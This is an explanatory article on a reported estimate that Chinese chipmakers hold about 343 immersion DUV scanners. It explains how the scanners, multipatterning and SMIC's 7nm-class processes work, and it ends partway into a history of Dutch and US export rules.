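# The report that China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV chipmaking tools

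## The report's claim and how immersion scanners work

Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion DUV scanners at the start of 2026, according to an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a think tank in Washington. These machines project circuit patterns onto silicon with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, through a thin layer of water. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported the estimate on 5 October 2026, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gave its main figures the next day. About 270 of the 343 are NXT:1980i scanners from the Dutch company ASML. The estimate also lists 22 of ASML's newer NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. The NXT:1980i matters for AI because it can make 7nm-class processors without the more advanced EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners, which China cannot buy. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast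 of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, call the restrictions on lithography machines a crucial bottleneck for China's AI chip efforts, so the number of scanners already in Chinese factories affects how many AI chips China can make.

### What a scanner does in a fab

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, often sixty or more, on a disc of silicon 300 mm across, the wafer. A chip factory, or fab, builds the layers one at a time, and most of them go through the same cycle:

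1. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive film, over the wafer.
2. The scanner measures the wafer. One sensor maps its height, which can vary by as much as a thousand nanometres, and another finds the alignment marks that show where the earlier layers lie.
3. The scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size. A lens shrinks the image and projects it onto the resist.
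4. A developing liquid dissolves either the exposed resist or the unexposed resist, depending on the type, and leaves the pattern standing.
5. Other machines etch away the material that the resist no longer covers, or implant atoms into it. The fab strips off the remaining resist, lays down new material and starts again.

The scanner exposes the wafer one field at a time. Raaijmakers (2021), in a report on ASML's engineering, compares the process to a photocopier because the mask and the wafer move while a band of light sweeps across the pattern. Each sweep fills a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, and the scanner repeats the exposure until it has covered the wafer. The field size limits a single chip to 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI processors come close to that limit.

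Makers rate scanners in wafers per hour, counting a wafer each time it passes through the machine. If a chip design needs thirty immersion exposures, a scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour completes the immersion work for about nine wafers an hour, before allowing for downtime.

Fabs keep their best scanners for the layers that need them. In a chip with sixty layers, only some have patterns fine enough to need an immersion scanner. Fabs print much of the rest at lower cost with "dry" scanners, which have air between the lens and the wafer. Fabs that own EUV scanners also mix types. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* describes chips in which EUV prints one or two of the most complicated layers and older technology can handle many of the others. Immersion scanners are therefore standard in nearly every modern fab, whether it makes AI processors, memory or chips for cars, so owning one doesn't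 by itself show what a fab intends to make.

### What "7nm" means

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 28nm, 14nm or 7nm. Decades ago the number roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip. It no longer does, and a 7nm process is just one that packs transistors more densely than the 10nm or 14nm process before it. In the 7nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, the most closely spaced metal lines repeat every 40 nm.

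The names of chipmaking processes are a poor guide to the size of a chip's features. Killian (2026) reports in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has reached a smaller gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next) than Intel has in its 18A process, whose name alludes to 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm. This doesn't show that SMIC's chips are better than Intel's, because speed, power use and the share of chips that work depend on much besides gate pitch.

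The label "7nm-class" is still useful for grouping chips of roughly similar density, but it doesn't show whether a given scanner can print them. Working that out requires a formula and the pitch, which is the distance from one line in a pattern to the next.

### How fine a pattern one exposure can print

The formula gives the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines. When lines and gaps are equally wide, the half-pitch is the width of one line.

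**smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture**

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather and focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it has a limit. A mask with closely spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens must catch at least two of these beams, or no lines appear on the wafer. Lighting the mask at a slant allows the closest spacing, because two neighbouring beams can then enter at opposite edges of the lens. This gives k1 = 0.25, the lowest value possible in a single exposure.

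The NXT:1980i uses light of 193 nm and a lens with an aperture of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.27, the formula gives:

0.27 × 193 / 1.35 = 38.6 nm

ASML's product page for one version of the scanner, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, lists a resolution of 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.266. The physical limit is a k1 of 0.25, or 35.7 nm, so the machine already works within about 6% of it. The 38 nm figure applies to dipole illumination, in which the light arrives from two opposite sides, and this works only if the fine lines all run in one direction. With light from four sides, the figure rises to 40 nm.

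Published resolution figures also depend on who is measuring and why. The announcement *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) reported a demonstrated resolution of 36.5 nm for an earlier immersion scanner. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* listed the same machine at 40 nm and its successor at 38 nm. The 36.5 nm figure was presumably a best result, and the 40 nm figure a level that fabs could rely on. Chip area scales with the square of feature size, so even shrinking features from 40 to 38 nm reduces the silicon a chip needs by about 10%.

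A half-pitch of 38 nm means lines that repeat every 76 nm. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* says immersion scanners can print 28nm-class features in a single exposure. This is compatible with a 38 nm half-pitch because "28nm" is the name of a process generation, not a measurement of its features. A single immersion exposure cannot print TSMC's 40 nm pitch, so a fab has to build such a layer from several exposures or etching steps, a technique known as multipatterning.

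EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, one fourteenth of 193 nm, and most EUV scanners in use have an aperture of 0.33. With the same k1 as before:

0.27 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 11 nm

ASML rates these scanners more cautiously at 13 nm, equivalent to a k1 of about 0.32. Either way, a single EUV exposure can print a 40 nm pitch, with lines about a third as wide as a single immersion exposure can print. The gain would be larger if the aperture were not so small. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains that EUV is difficult because almost every known material absorbs light of this wavelength. An EUV scanner therefore has to use mirrors instead of lenses, and it makes its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. AEI puts the price at $150 million to $400 million per machine.

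### Why water helps

The numerical aperture is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer. Air has an index of 1, and no sine exceeds 1, so a dry scanner cannot reach an aperture of 1. In practice, dry scanners reached at most 0.93. Purified water has an index of about 1.44 for light of 193 nm. Multiplying that by a sine of 0.94, nearly the same angle as in the best dry lens, gives an aperture of 1.35.

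Light slows down in water and its wavelength shrinks, so light of 193 nm in air has a wavelength of about 134 nm in water. In the early 2000s, chipmakers expected to move from 193 nm light to a new source at 157 nm. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), ASML's own history of the technology, recounts how that plan failed. The new lenses needed calcium fluoride, and tests on prototypes showed that the crystal split the light in two and blurred the image. Engineers discussing the problem at a conference in December 2001 turned to an old idea from microscopy, putting a layer of water under the lens. With water, 193 nm light would have a shorter effective wavelength than the 157 nm source, and chipmakers could keep their existing masks and resists.

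ASML had images from a prototype by autumn 2003. Making the method work in a factory took longer, because bubbles under the lens spoiled the image and stray droplets reacted with the resist. ASML addressed these problems with the immersion hood, a ring around the last lens element that holds the water in place while the wafer moves quickly beneath it. In 2006 the company released a volume-production scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.2, and by 2007 it had reached 1.35.

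The aperture has stayed at that value because a higher one would need a fluid that bends light more than water does, and no such fluid has reached production. ASML (2008) announced its first 38 nm immersion scanner for high-volume manufacturing and said it took immersion to the limit of single-patterning lithography. ASML's later immersion scanners print no finer in one exposure, but they are faster and place one pattern on top of another more accurately.

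### Overlay

Overlay is the error, in nanometres, in placing one printed layer or exposure on top of another. For example, if a fab prints a layer of tiny contacts slightly to one side of the wires below, the contacts touch less of each wire. Bart Paarhuis of ASML, quoted by Raaijmakers, says the smaller contact area increases electrical resistance, which makes the chip slower and increases its energy use. If the error is large enough, the chip doesn't work at all.

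Overlay matters more with multipatterning. When a fab prints a second set of lines in the gaps between the first, the scanner must center the new lines in those gaps. An error of 2.5 nm is minor next to a line 38 nm wide, but it is more than a tenth of the width of the gaps that remain after the second exposure, which are less than 20 nm. Jos Benschop of ASML told Hofman that with multipatterning, overlay replaced resolution as the critical parameter for making chips smaller.

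The size of the error depends on which machines print the two layers, and specifications give separate figures for the two cases:

- **Single-machine overlay** applies when the same scanner prints both layers, with the wafer on the same table (ASML's term is "dedicated chuck"). Every lens distorts the image slightly in its own way. If one scanner prints both layers, it repeats its own distortions, and they largely cancel out.
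- **Matched-machine overlay** applies when one scanner prints the first layer and another prints the second. Their distortions differ, so the error is larger.

ASML measures the single-machine figure by printing a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, printing a second layer of marks with the same scanner, and using the alignment sensor to compare the two sets of positions.

A busy fab would rather work to the matched-machine figure, because it can then send a wafer to whichever scanner is free. Using the same machine for all of a wafer's critical layers gives better overlay, but wafers have to queue. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML specifies overlay of at most 1.6 nm on one machine and at most 2.5 nm between matched machines. ASML (2015) reported lower figures, 1.2 nm and about 2 nm, when it shipped the first one. Here too, the lower figures are from a good demonstration, while the specifications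 are what ASML commits to.

Both figures come from test wafers. On real product wafers, heat and stress from earlier processing steps bend the silicon, which increases the total error. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* gives the requirement for a 7nm process as 3.5 nm on the product, with a budget of 2.5 nm for the scanner. The NXT:1980Di just meets that budget. This is the technical basis for calling the 270 scanners 7nm-capable, which is a fair description of the machines but doesn't indicate how many of the chips would work.

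### ASML's immersion models

The table compares the main models in ASML's NXT series, which began with the launch of the NXT:1950i in December 2008 (ASML, 2008). Most figures are ASML's own specifications, from its NXT:1980Di page and from *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*. The overlay and speed of the NXT:1950i and the single-machine overlay of the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i come from Raaijmakers. A dash marks a missing figure.

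| Model | Resolution (nm) | Overlay, one machine (nm) | Overlay, matched machines (nm) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 38 | 3 | – | 175 |
| NXT:1965Ci | 38 | 2.5 | 4.5 | – |
| NXT:1970Ci | 38 | – | – | about 250 |
| NXT:1980Di | 38 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 275 |
| NXT:1980Fi | 38 | – | 2.5 | 330 |
| NXT:2000i | 38 | 1.4 | – | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | 38 | 1.0 | about 1.5 | 295 |
| NXT:2100i | 38 | 0.9 | 1.3 | – |

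Two of the entries are calculated from ASML's comparisons between models. ASML announced the NXT:1980Di as 10% faster than the NXT:1970Ci, which puts the older model at about 250 wafers an hour. It also describes the NXT:2100i's matched overlay as 13% better than the NXT:2050i's.

Every scanner in the table has the same resolution. In one exposure, an NXT:1980i prints lines as fine as an NXT:2100i does, and the newer machine mainly offers tighter overlay. Export rules that try to separate "advanced" immersion scanners from ordinary ones have therefore had to use overlay as the criterion. The dividing line is hard to defend on technical grounds because an overlay of 1.6 nm on one side and 1.4 nm on the other is only a difference of degree.

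ASML also advertises an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i, measured on product wafers with one layer from the immersion scanner and the other from an EUV scanner. This test is harder than the one used for the NXT:1980i, so the scanners' overlay figures can't be compared directly.

The NXT:1980i family includes scanners of different speeds. The newest, the NXT:1980Fi, handles 330 wafers an hour, a fifth more than the older NXT:1980Di, so 270 NXT:1980Fi scanners would have the same capacity as 324 NXT:1980Di scanners. Upgrades can also make a scanner perform better than it did when it was sold. ASML designed the NXT:1970Ci so that engineers can upgrade it in the customer's fab to the performance of an NXT:1980Di, and it has offered upgrades for earlier NXT models too.

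A scanner's hourly rating assumes that it runs without pause. At its rated 275 wafers an hour, an NXT:2000i would process 6,600 in a day, but ASML gives the model's record as 4,600. Estimates of chip output based on the rated speed therefore need to allow for a shortfall of at least 30%.

### Who makes the scanners

ASML is the only company that has developed commercial EUV scanners. Low and colleagues cite a count of about 5,100 suppliers that ASML relies on. Each machine has more than 100,000 components.

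ASML has one established competitor in immersion scanners, Nikon of Japan. Nikon released the first DUV lithography tool of any kind in 1988, with a resolution of 500 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography*. Immersion scanners now come "almost exclusively" from ASML, according to Ball's (2025) written testimony to the US House of Representatives. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive whose clients include major Chinese chipmakers said that most production lines in China still run on ASML or Nikon machines, even if the models are old.

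ASML had delivered more than 1,100 immersion scanners worldwide by August 2023, about 80% of them from the NXT series. It expects to ship about 130 in 2026, the same as in 2025, and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. The 270 NXT:1980i scanners in the CTS estimate equal a little over two years of ASML's worldwide immersion shipments at the 2026 rate.

Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found from 2025 data that Chinese toolmakers' market share had kept rising in machines that etch wafers, deposit material on them and implant ions in them. Lithography remained one of China's weakest segments. Chinese firms have begun to build immersion scanners, but the ones CTS counted were imported.

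## Making 7nm chips without EUV, 2019 to 2026

Chipmakers use multipatterning to reduce the 76 to 80 nm pitch of a single immersion exposure to the 40 nm pitch of a 7nm-class chip. TSMC's first 7nm process, which entered volume production in April 2018, used only DUV scanners. TSMC and Samsung began making 7nm chips with EUV in 2019, and according to AEI, the Netherlands banned exports of EUV scanners to China the same year. SMIC has relied on multipatterning ever since, and now takes it further than TSMC did on one wiring layer.

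### Repeated exposure and etching

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch. The fab prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. To make lines 40 nm apart, it works as follows:

1. Design software sorts the lines alternately into two sets, and each set gets its own mask. The lines in each set are 80 nm apart, which an immersion scanner can print.
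2. The scanner exposes the first mask. The fab etches the pattern into a hard mask, a durable film beneath the resist, and strips off the resist.
3. The fab applies new resist. The scanner exposes the second mask, whose lines fall midway between those of the first.
4. Another etch adds these lines to the hard mask, and a final etch transfers the whole pattern to the material below.

Each finished line is about 20 nm wide, although the scanner's resolution is 38 nm. The resolution limits how close together the lines can be, but a fab can make each line thinner by changing the exposure dose or etching away its sides.

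The second mask doubles the time and cost of fabrication, according to Liao (2018) in *Litho-Etch-Litho-Etch (LELE)/Pitch Splitting*, but the method gives designers more freedom. *Overlay error components in double-patterning lithography*, by Nagaswami, Sinha and colleagues, lists it among the leading methods for logic chips, whose layouts are less regular than those of memory chips. However, if three shapes all lie too close to one another, two masks cannot separate them, so the designer has to move a shape or the fab has to add a third mask.

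### Self-aligned double and quadruple patterning

Self-aligned double patterning needs only one exposure to create the lines. The fab prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the ridges and keeps the coating. A ridge has two sides, so each one leaves two lines. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, notes that fabs have used the method in volume production for many years. For lines 40 nm apart, the steps are:

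1. The scanner prints ridges 80 nm apart, and the fab thins them to 20 nm. The gaps between them are now 60 nm wide.
2. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the ridges.
3. An etch that works straight down removes the film from all horizontal surfaces. Only the film on the sides of the ridges remains, as thin walls called spacers.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. The spacers are 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm between them, so there is a line every 40 nm.

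Self-aligned quadruple patterning goes through the cycle twice, using the first spacers as the ridges for the second coating. To get from 80 nm to 20 nm, the fab puts a 10 nm coating on ridges 30 nm wide. Removing the ridges leaves walls 10 nm wide, one every 40 nm. A second 10 nm coating on these walls produces lines 10 nm wide, one every 20 nm.

| Method | Starting from 80 nm | Starting from 76 nm |
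|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 76 nm |
| Double patterning | 40 nm | 38 nm |
| Quadruple patterning | 20 nm | 19 nm |

One exposure creates the lines, but each spacer forms a closed loop around its ridge, and a circuit needs separate wires of particular lengths. The fab therefore prints at least one more mask, a cut mask, to remove the unwanted pieces. According to AEI's analysis, fabs without EUV expose each critical layer two, three or even four times. This is literally true of litho-etch-litho-etch and its longer versions. In the self-aligned methods, deposition and etching machines do much of the additional work, so a quadruple-patterned layer doesn't necessarily take four times as much scanner time.

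### Which layers need which method

The finest patterns in a 7nm-class chip are at the bottom. Fins are upright strips of silicon that carry the current through each transistor, and gates are lines across the fins that switch the current on and off. The metal wiring layers sit above them, are numbered upwards from M0, and generally get coarser with height.

WikiChip's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists the pitch and method for each layer of N7, the process that TSMC introduced in 2018. The measurements for N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), for which Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone chip and examined the slices under an electron microscope. They identified the method for the fins and for M0 to M2. The methods for the other N+3 layers in the table are inferred from the pitch.

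| Layer | TSMC N7 pitch (nm) | N7 method | SMIC N+3 pitch (nm) | N+3 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 | quadruple | about 32 | quadruple |
| Gates | 57 | double | 57 | double |
| M0 | 40 | double | 32.5 | quadruple |
| M1 | 40 | double | 38 | double |
| M2 | 40 | double | 40 | double |
| M3 | 40 | double | 44 | double |
| M4 | 40 | double | 80–82 | single |
| M5–M6 | 76 | single | 80–82 | single |
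| M7–M9 | 76 | single | 128 | single |
| M10 | 124 | single | 128 | single |
| M11 | 720 | single | 148 | single |

TSMC chose its pitches to suit the scanner. According to WikiChip, it stopped at 40 nm for the wiring so that double patterning would be enough, and it set the next group of layers at 76 nm, the finest pitch a single exposure can print. SMIC has reduced its M1 pitch to 38 nm, the limit for double patterning, and its M0 pitch is too fine for that technique.

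The quadrupled layers need surprisingly little resolution from the scanner. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC prints the original ridges 128 nm apart, based on the spacing of the fins in a processor core and a neighbouring memory block. An immersion scanner can do this easily, and according to the resolution formula, a good dry scanner could too. The hard parts are coating, etching and placing the later masks accurately.

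Six of the N+3 layers in the table need multipatterning. The table omits the contacts and vias, the vertical connections between layers, which are also hard to print. AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7nm chip, with about a dozen critical layers that a DUV-only fab has to double- or quadruple-pattern. ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it has to use immersion scanners for the transistor layers as well.

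### Why overlay becomes the limit

In a wiring pattern with a 40 nm pitch, the wires and gaps are each 20 nm wide. Suppose a fab makes the pattern by litho-etch-litho-etch and the second set of wires lands 2.5 nm too far to the right, the most that ASML's specification allows between two NXT:1980Di scanners. The gaps then alternate between 22.5 nm and 17.5 nm. The wires on either side of a narrow gap are an eighth closer together than intended, which increases the capacitance between them and slows the signals. In some versions of the process, the two exposures define the gaps instead, so the wires alternate between 17.5 nm and 22.5 nm. The thin wires have about 14% more resistance than intended.

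The average electrical effect of overlay error can be small. Ghaida and Gupta found in *Design-Overlay Interactions in Metal Double Patterning* that it changed capacitance by less than 3.4% on average in one of the main variants of double patterning. But chips fail at the unusual spots where a misplaced line is also too wide or has a rough edge. Engineers call the combined result edge placement error. Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, simulated many combinations of random errors in a layer made with four rounds of exposure and etching to find out which process steps contribute most to it.

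Four rounds leave much less room than two. At a 20 nm pitch the gaps are only 10 nm wide, so an error of 2.5 nm takes up a quarter of a gap. If the fab aligns every mask to the layer below, neighbouring lines can both be out of place, and two independent errors of 2.5 nm typically combine to:

√(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 nm

That is more than a third of the gap.

Self-aligned patterning avoids this problem because the spacers stay attached to the ridge wherever it lands. Line spacing then depends on the width of the ridge and the thickness of the film. If either is wrong, the gaps alternate between wide and narrow, an effect called pitch walking. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, puts pitch walking at a few to several percent in the best case. Five percent of a 40 nm pitch is 2 nm, which is smaller than the worst overlay error but still significant. In SMIC's quadrupled M0 layer, Ahmad and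 Wagner found wires that alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

Overlay matters again when the fab cuts the lines. The gaps in SMIC's M0 layer are about 10 nm wide. To remove part of one wire without damaging its neighbours, the edges of the cut should fall in the middle of the gaps, which leaves a margin of about 5 nm on each side. An overlay error of 2.5 nm uses up half of that margin, before any error in the size of the cut. SemiWiki describes a way to relax the requirement, in which neighbouring lines are exposed to different etches, so a misplaced cut doesn't damage the adjacent line.

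These margins also limit what a fab can do with the NXT:1980i beyond 7nm. For a 5nm process, AnandTech gives ASML's overlay requirement as 2.4 nm on the product, with 1.9 nm allowed for the scanner. The NXT:1980Di's overlay is within the scanner limit only when a wafer stays on one machine, where it is 1.6 nm, compared with 2.5 nm across matched machines. A fab could try to make 5nm-class chips on the NXT:1980Di by sending each wafer back to the same machine for all its critical layers, but this would lengthen queues. The 28 newer NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i scanners in the CTS estimate would not need this workaround.

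### From TSMC's N7 to SMIC's N+3

Huawei sold phones with 7nm chips made entirely with DUV before SMIC could make 7nm chips. In 2018, TSMC used its N7 process to make Apple's A12 and the Kirin 980, which was designed by Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon. In 2019, TSMC introduced N7+, which used EUV for four layers and, according to WikiChip, fitted about 20% more transistors into the same area. Ahmad and Wagner say that Huawei was the only customer for N7+. US export controls ended Huawei's access to TSMC in late 2020.

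SMIC was selling 7nm-class chips by 2022, made with N+1, the first of three 7nm generations. The second, N+2, drew far more attention because Huawei used it for the Kirin 9000S, the processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023. *Technology Discovery*, from the Canadian teardown company TechInsights, describes how the company's analysts identified the process. The chip's features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of 5nm chips, and its gates, fins and lower metal layers matched a 7nm process. The chip measured 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process.

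Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons with N+3 imply that N+2 had an M0 pitch of 40 nm and M1 and M2 pitches of about 42 nm. Double patterning can produce all three, so SMIC's wiring required only techniques that TSMC had already used in 2018. SMIC also had the same type of equipment as TSMC. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes China's 7nm chips to DUV scanners that Chinese firms stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect.

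Huawei stayed on N+2 for its next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. The Kirin 9030, which appeared in the Mate 80 series in late 2025, used N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology, significantly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Observers had speculated when the chip appeared that SMIC had reached 5nm.

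Ahmad and Wagner's 2026 teardown puts the density of SMIC's process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an updated 7nm process that uses EUV, reaches 107.7 million by the same measure, and WikiChip calculates 91.2 million for the original N7. SMIC has therefore passed the density of a process that uses EUV, although N6 has been in production since 2020.

Finer lines account for only part of the gain. SMIC also uses two fins per transistor, places the electrical contact directly above the active part of the gate, and leaves a narrower break between neighbouring circuit blocks. Together with the tighter pitches, these changes reduced the height of the standard cell, the basic block of a chip layout, from 252 nm in N+2 to 228 nm. SMIC also reduced gate spacing by about 9.5%, so each cell takes up about 18% less area.

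Despite its density, Huawei's Kirin 9030 lags behind Apple's chips in performance. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster on integer calculations. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both the manufacturing process and Huawei's core designs. Apple's chips are also made on much newer TSMC processes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to DUV.

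Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, raises density by stacking two layers vertically. TechNode (2026) reported at its launch in September that, according to Huawei, the chip doesn't depend on a finer manufacturing process. A teardown by the technology channel Geekerwan found two pieces of silicon with their metal layers bonded face to face. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC apparently made the computing layer on N+3 and the other layer, which holds memory and input/output circuits, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) also describes the lower layer as mostly memory and input/output.

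Stacking shortens the wires inside the chip and fits more transistors on a given area of the phone's circuit board. It doesn't reduce the number of wafers SMIC has to process, because each phone chip now contains two pieces of silicon. About 80,000 vertical connections also pass through the lower piece, and the space around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

### What it costs to do without EUV

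AEI estimates that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which also has EUV machines. TSMC's plans for its 5nm process illustrate how many steps EUV can replace. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, reported from a TSMC presentation in 2018 that the process would need 30% fewer masks than N7, TSMC's 7nm process, while packing logic 1.8 times as densely.

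Each mask layer also commonly takes a fab one to one and a half days, including coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, so a dozen extra masks delay a wafer by roughly two weeks. The delay means that more unfinished wafers are in the factory at any time and that engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change has worked, though it doesn't by itself reduce the fab's output.

The cost estimates for SMIC are much less certain than the measurements of its chips. AEI cites an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields, the share of chips that work, as low as 20%. These figures can't both describe the cost of a working chip. About 450 chips the size of the Kirin 9030, roughly 140 mm², fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20%, 90 of them work. If TSMC's yield were 80%, it would get 360. With wafers that cost 45% more, SMIC's cost per working chip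 would be:

1.45 × 360 / 90 = 5.8 times TSMC's

The 40–50% figure therefore makes more sense as a difference in the cost or price of a wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Huawei is willing to put N+3 chips in several phone ranges, which suggests that production is past the experimental stage or that someone is absorbing a large loss.

Low yields do more damage to large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any falls exponentially with their area:

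**yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)**

An AI processor of 700 mm² has five times the area of the Kirin 9030. If 80% of the phone chips work, only 33% of the AI processors will be free of defects, because 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If 50% of the phone chips work, only 3% of the AI processors will be. Chip designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so the share they can sell is higher. The scaling still explains why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted N+3 as a working process for phones but expected low yields on data-centre chips and did not consider it viable for them.

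N+3's lower density also adds to the cost. TSMC's 5nm process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the same design would need about a fifth more silicon on N+3. The larger chip would be more likely to contain a defect.

Multipatterning can cost less than EUV for an individual layer. According to SemiWiki, two rounds of DUV exposure and etching are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half as much energy. Self-aligned doubling uses about two thirds as much energy as EUV, and even four rounds of exposure and etching use just under 85%. EUV requires fewer steps, but its scanners are expensive to buy and run, which offsets much of that advantage. These comparisons cover only the processing of a layer, however, and a fab's costs also depend on how many chips work. TSMC says that customers who move an existing N7 design to N6 get a better yield from a chip of the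 same size, because the process is simpler and has fewer masks.

### How much further DUV can go

Quadrupling is generally the furthest that chipmakers can stretch DUV economically, according to an older analysis by SemiAnalysis. SMIC is already at that limit with its fins and M0 layer. Sohail (2026), in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise*, reported in July that the head of Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's scanners, does not believe low-yield multipatterning is viable in the long term. Zeiss profits from EUV sales, but independent experts also think further advances are unlikely to be economical, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. The article also notes that DUV has already gone much further than many people expected.

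Earlier predictions of a technical limit look too pessimistic. TSMC said in 2018 that immersion scanners could not make chips on its 5nm process. The finest metal pitch in that process is 28 nm, which quadruple patterning can reach from ridges printed 112 nm apart. The number of masks and the accuracy needed to place them were therefore more serious obstacles than resolution.

Ahmad and Wagner have sketched how SMIC could match TSMC's 5nm density without EUV. Their hypothetical N+4 process would shrink the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm, and reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. Intel achieved a similar gate pitch without EUV in the process it now calls Intel 7. The wiring would be harder because M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm and M1 to 36 nm. Both are below the 38 nm limit for doubling, so SMIC would probably have to use quadrupling on three metal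 layers instead of one. SMIC could avoid quadrupling M1 by spacing its wires as widely as the gates, but designers would then have less room to route connections. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own and expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3.

A further generation, N+5, could move the power supply to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front and let SMIC relax M0 to about 34 nm, with an estimated density of 163.6 million. The fab would then face new problems, including thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides.

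Whether this is economical depends on the buyer's alternatives. A company that can order from TSMC has little reason to pay for SMIC's extra steps, but Huawei can't order from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that a domestic 7nm chip with a poor yield is still better for China than none, since the government puts self-sufficiency ahead of matching TSMC. Commercial limits alone are therefore a poor guide to when SMIC will stop. But whoever pays, a wafer that needs twice as many scanner hours still takes up twice as much of a limited fleet's capacity.

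Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Shanghai chipmaker Hua Hong at the government's direction, which gives a second group of fabs a use for immersion scanners in 7nm production.

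## Export rules and Chinese purchases, 2019 to 2025

Chinese chipmakers bought their immersion scanners while the Dutch and US governments were tightening export rules. ASML shipped the machines legally, according to AEI. Each new rule covered another group of scanners or buyers, and Chinese firms then bought more of the best scanners they could still get.

ASML ships most of its scanners from the Netherlands, so most of its exports need Dutch rather than American permission. US law applies to American equipment, to work by American citizens and companies, and to some foreign products that contain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules.

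| Date | Rule | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch refusal to license EUV | EUV scanners | All immersion scanners |
| October 2022 | US controls on advanced chipmaking | American equipment and support | ASML's immersion scanners |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence requirement | NXT:2000i and newer | NXT:1980i and older |
| October 2023 | US licence requirement for advanced fabs | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | The same scanners for other Chinese fabs |
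| September 2024 | Extended Dutch licence requirement | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Licensed sales, and scanners with overlay above 2.40 nm |
| December 2024 | US rule on foreign-made equipment | Equipment from many other countries | Exports from the Netherlands and Japan |

### EUV and the first US rules, 2019 to 2022

Much of the evidence on Chinese purchases comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It collected sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers and published its findings in October 2025.

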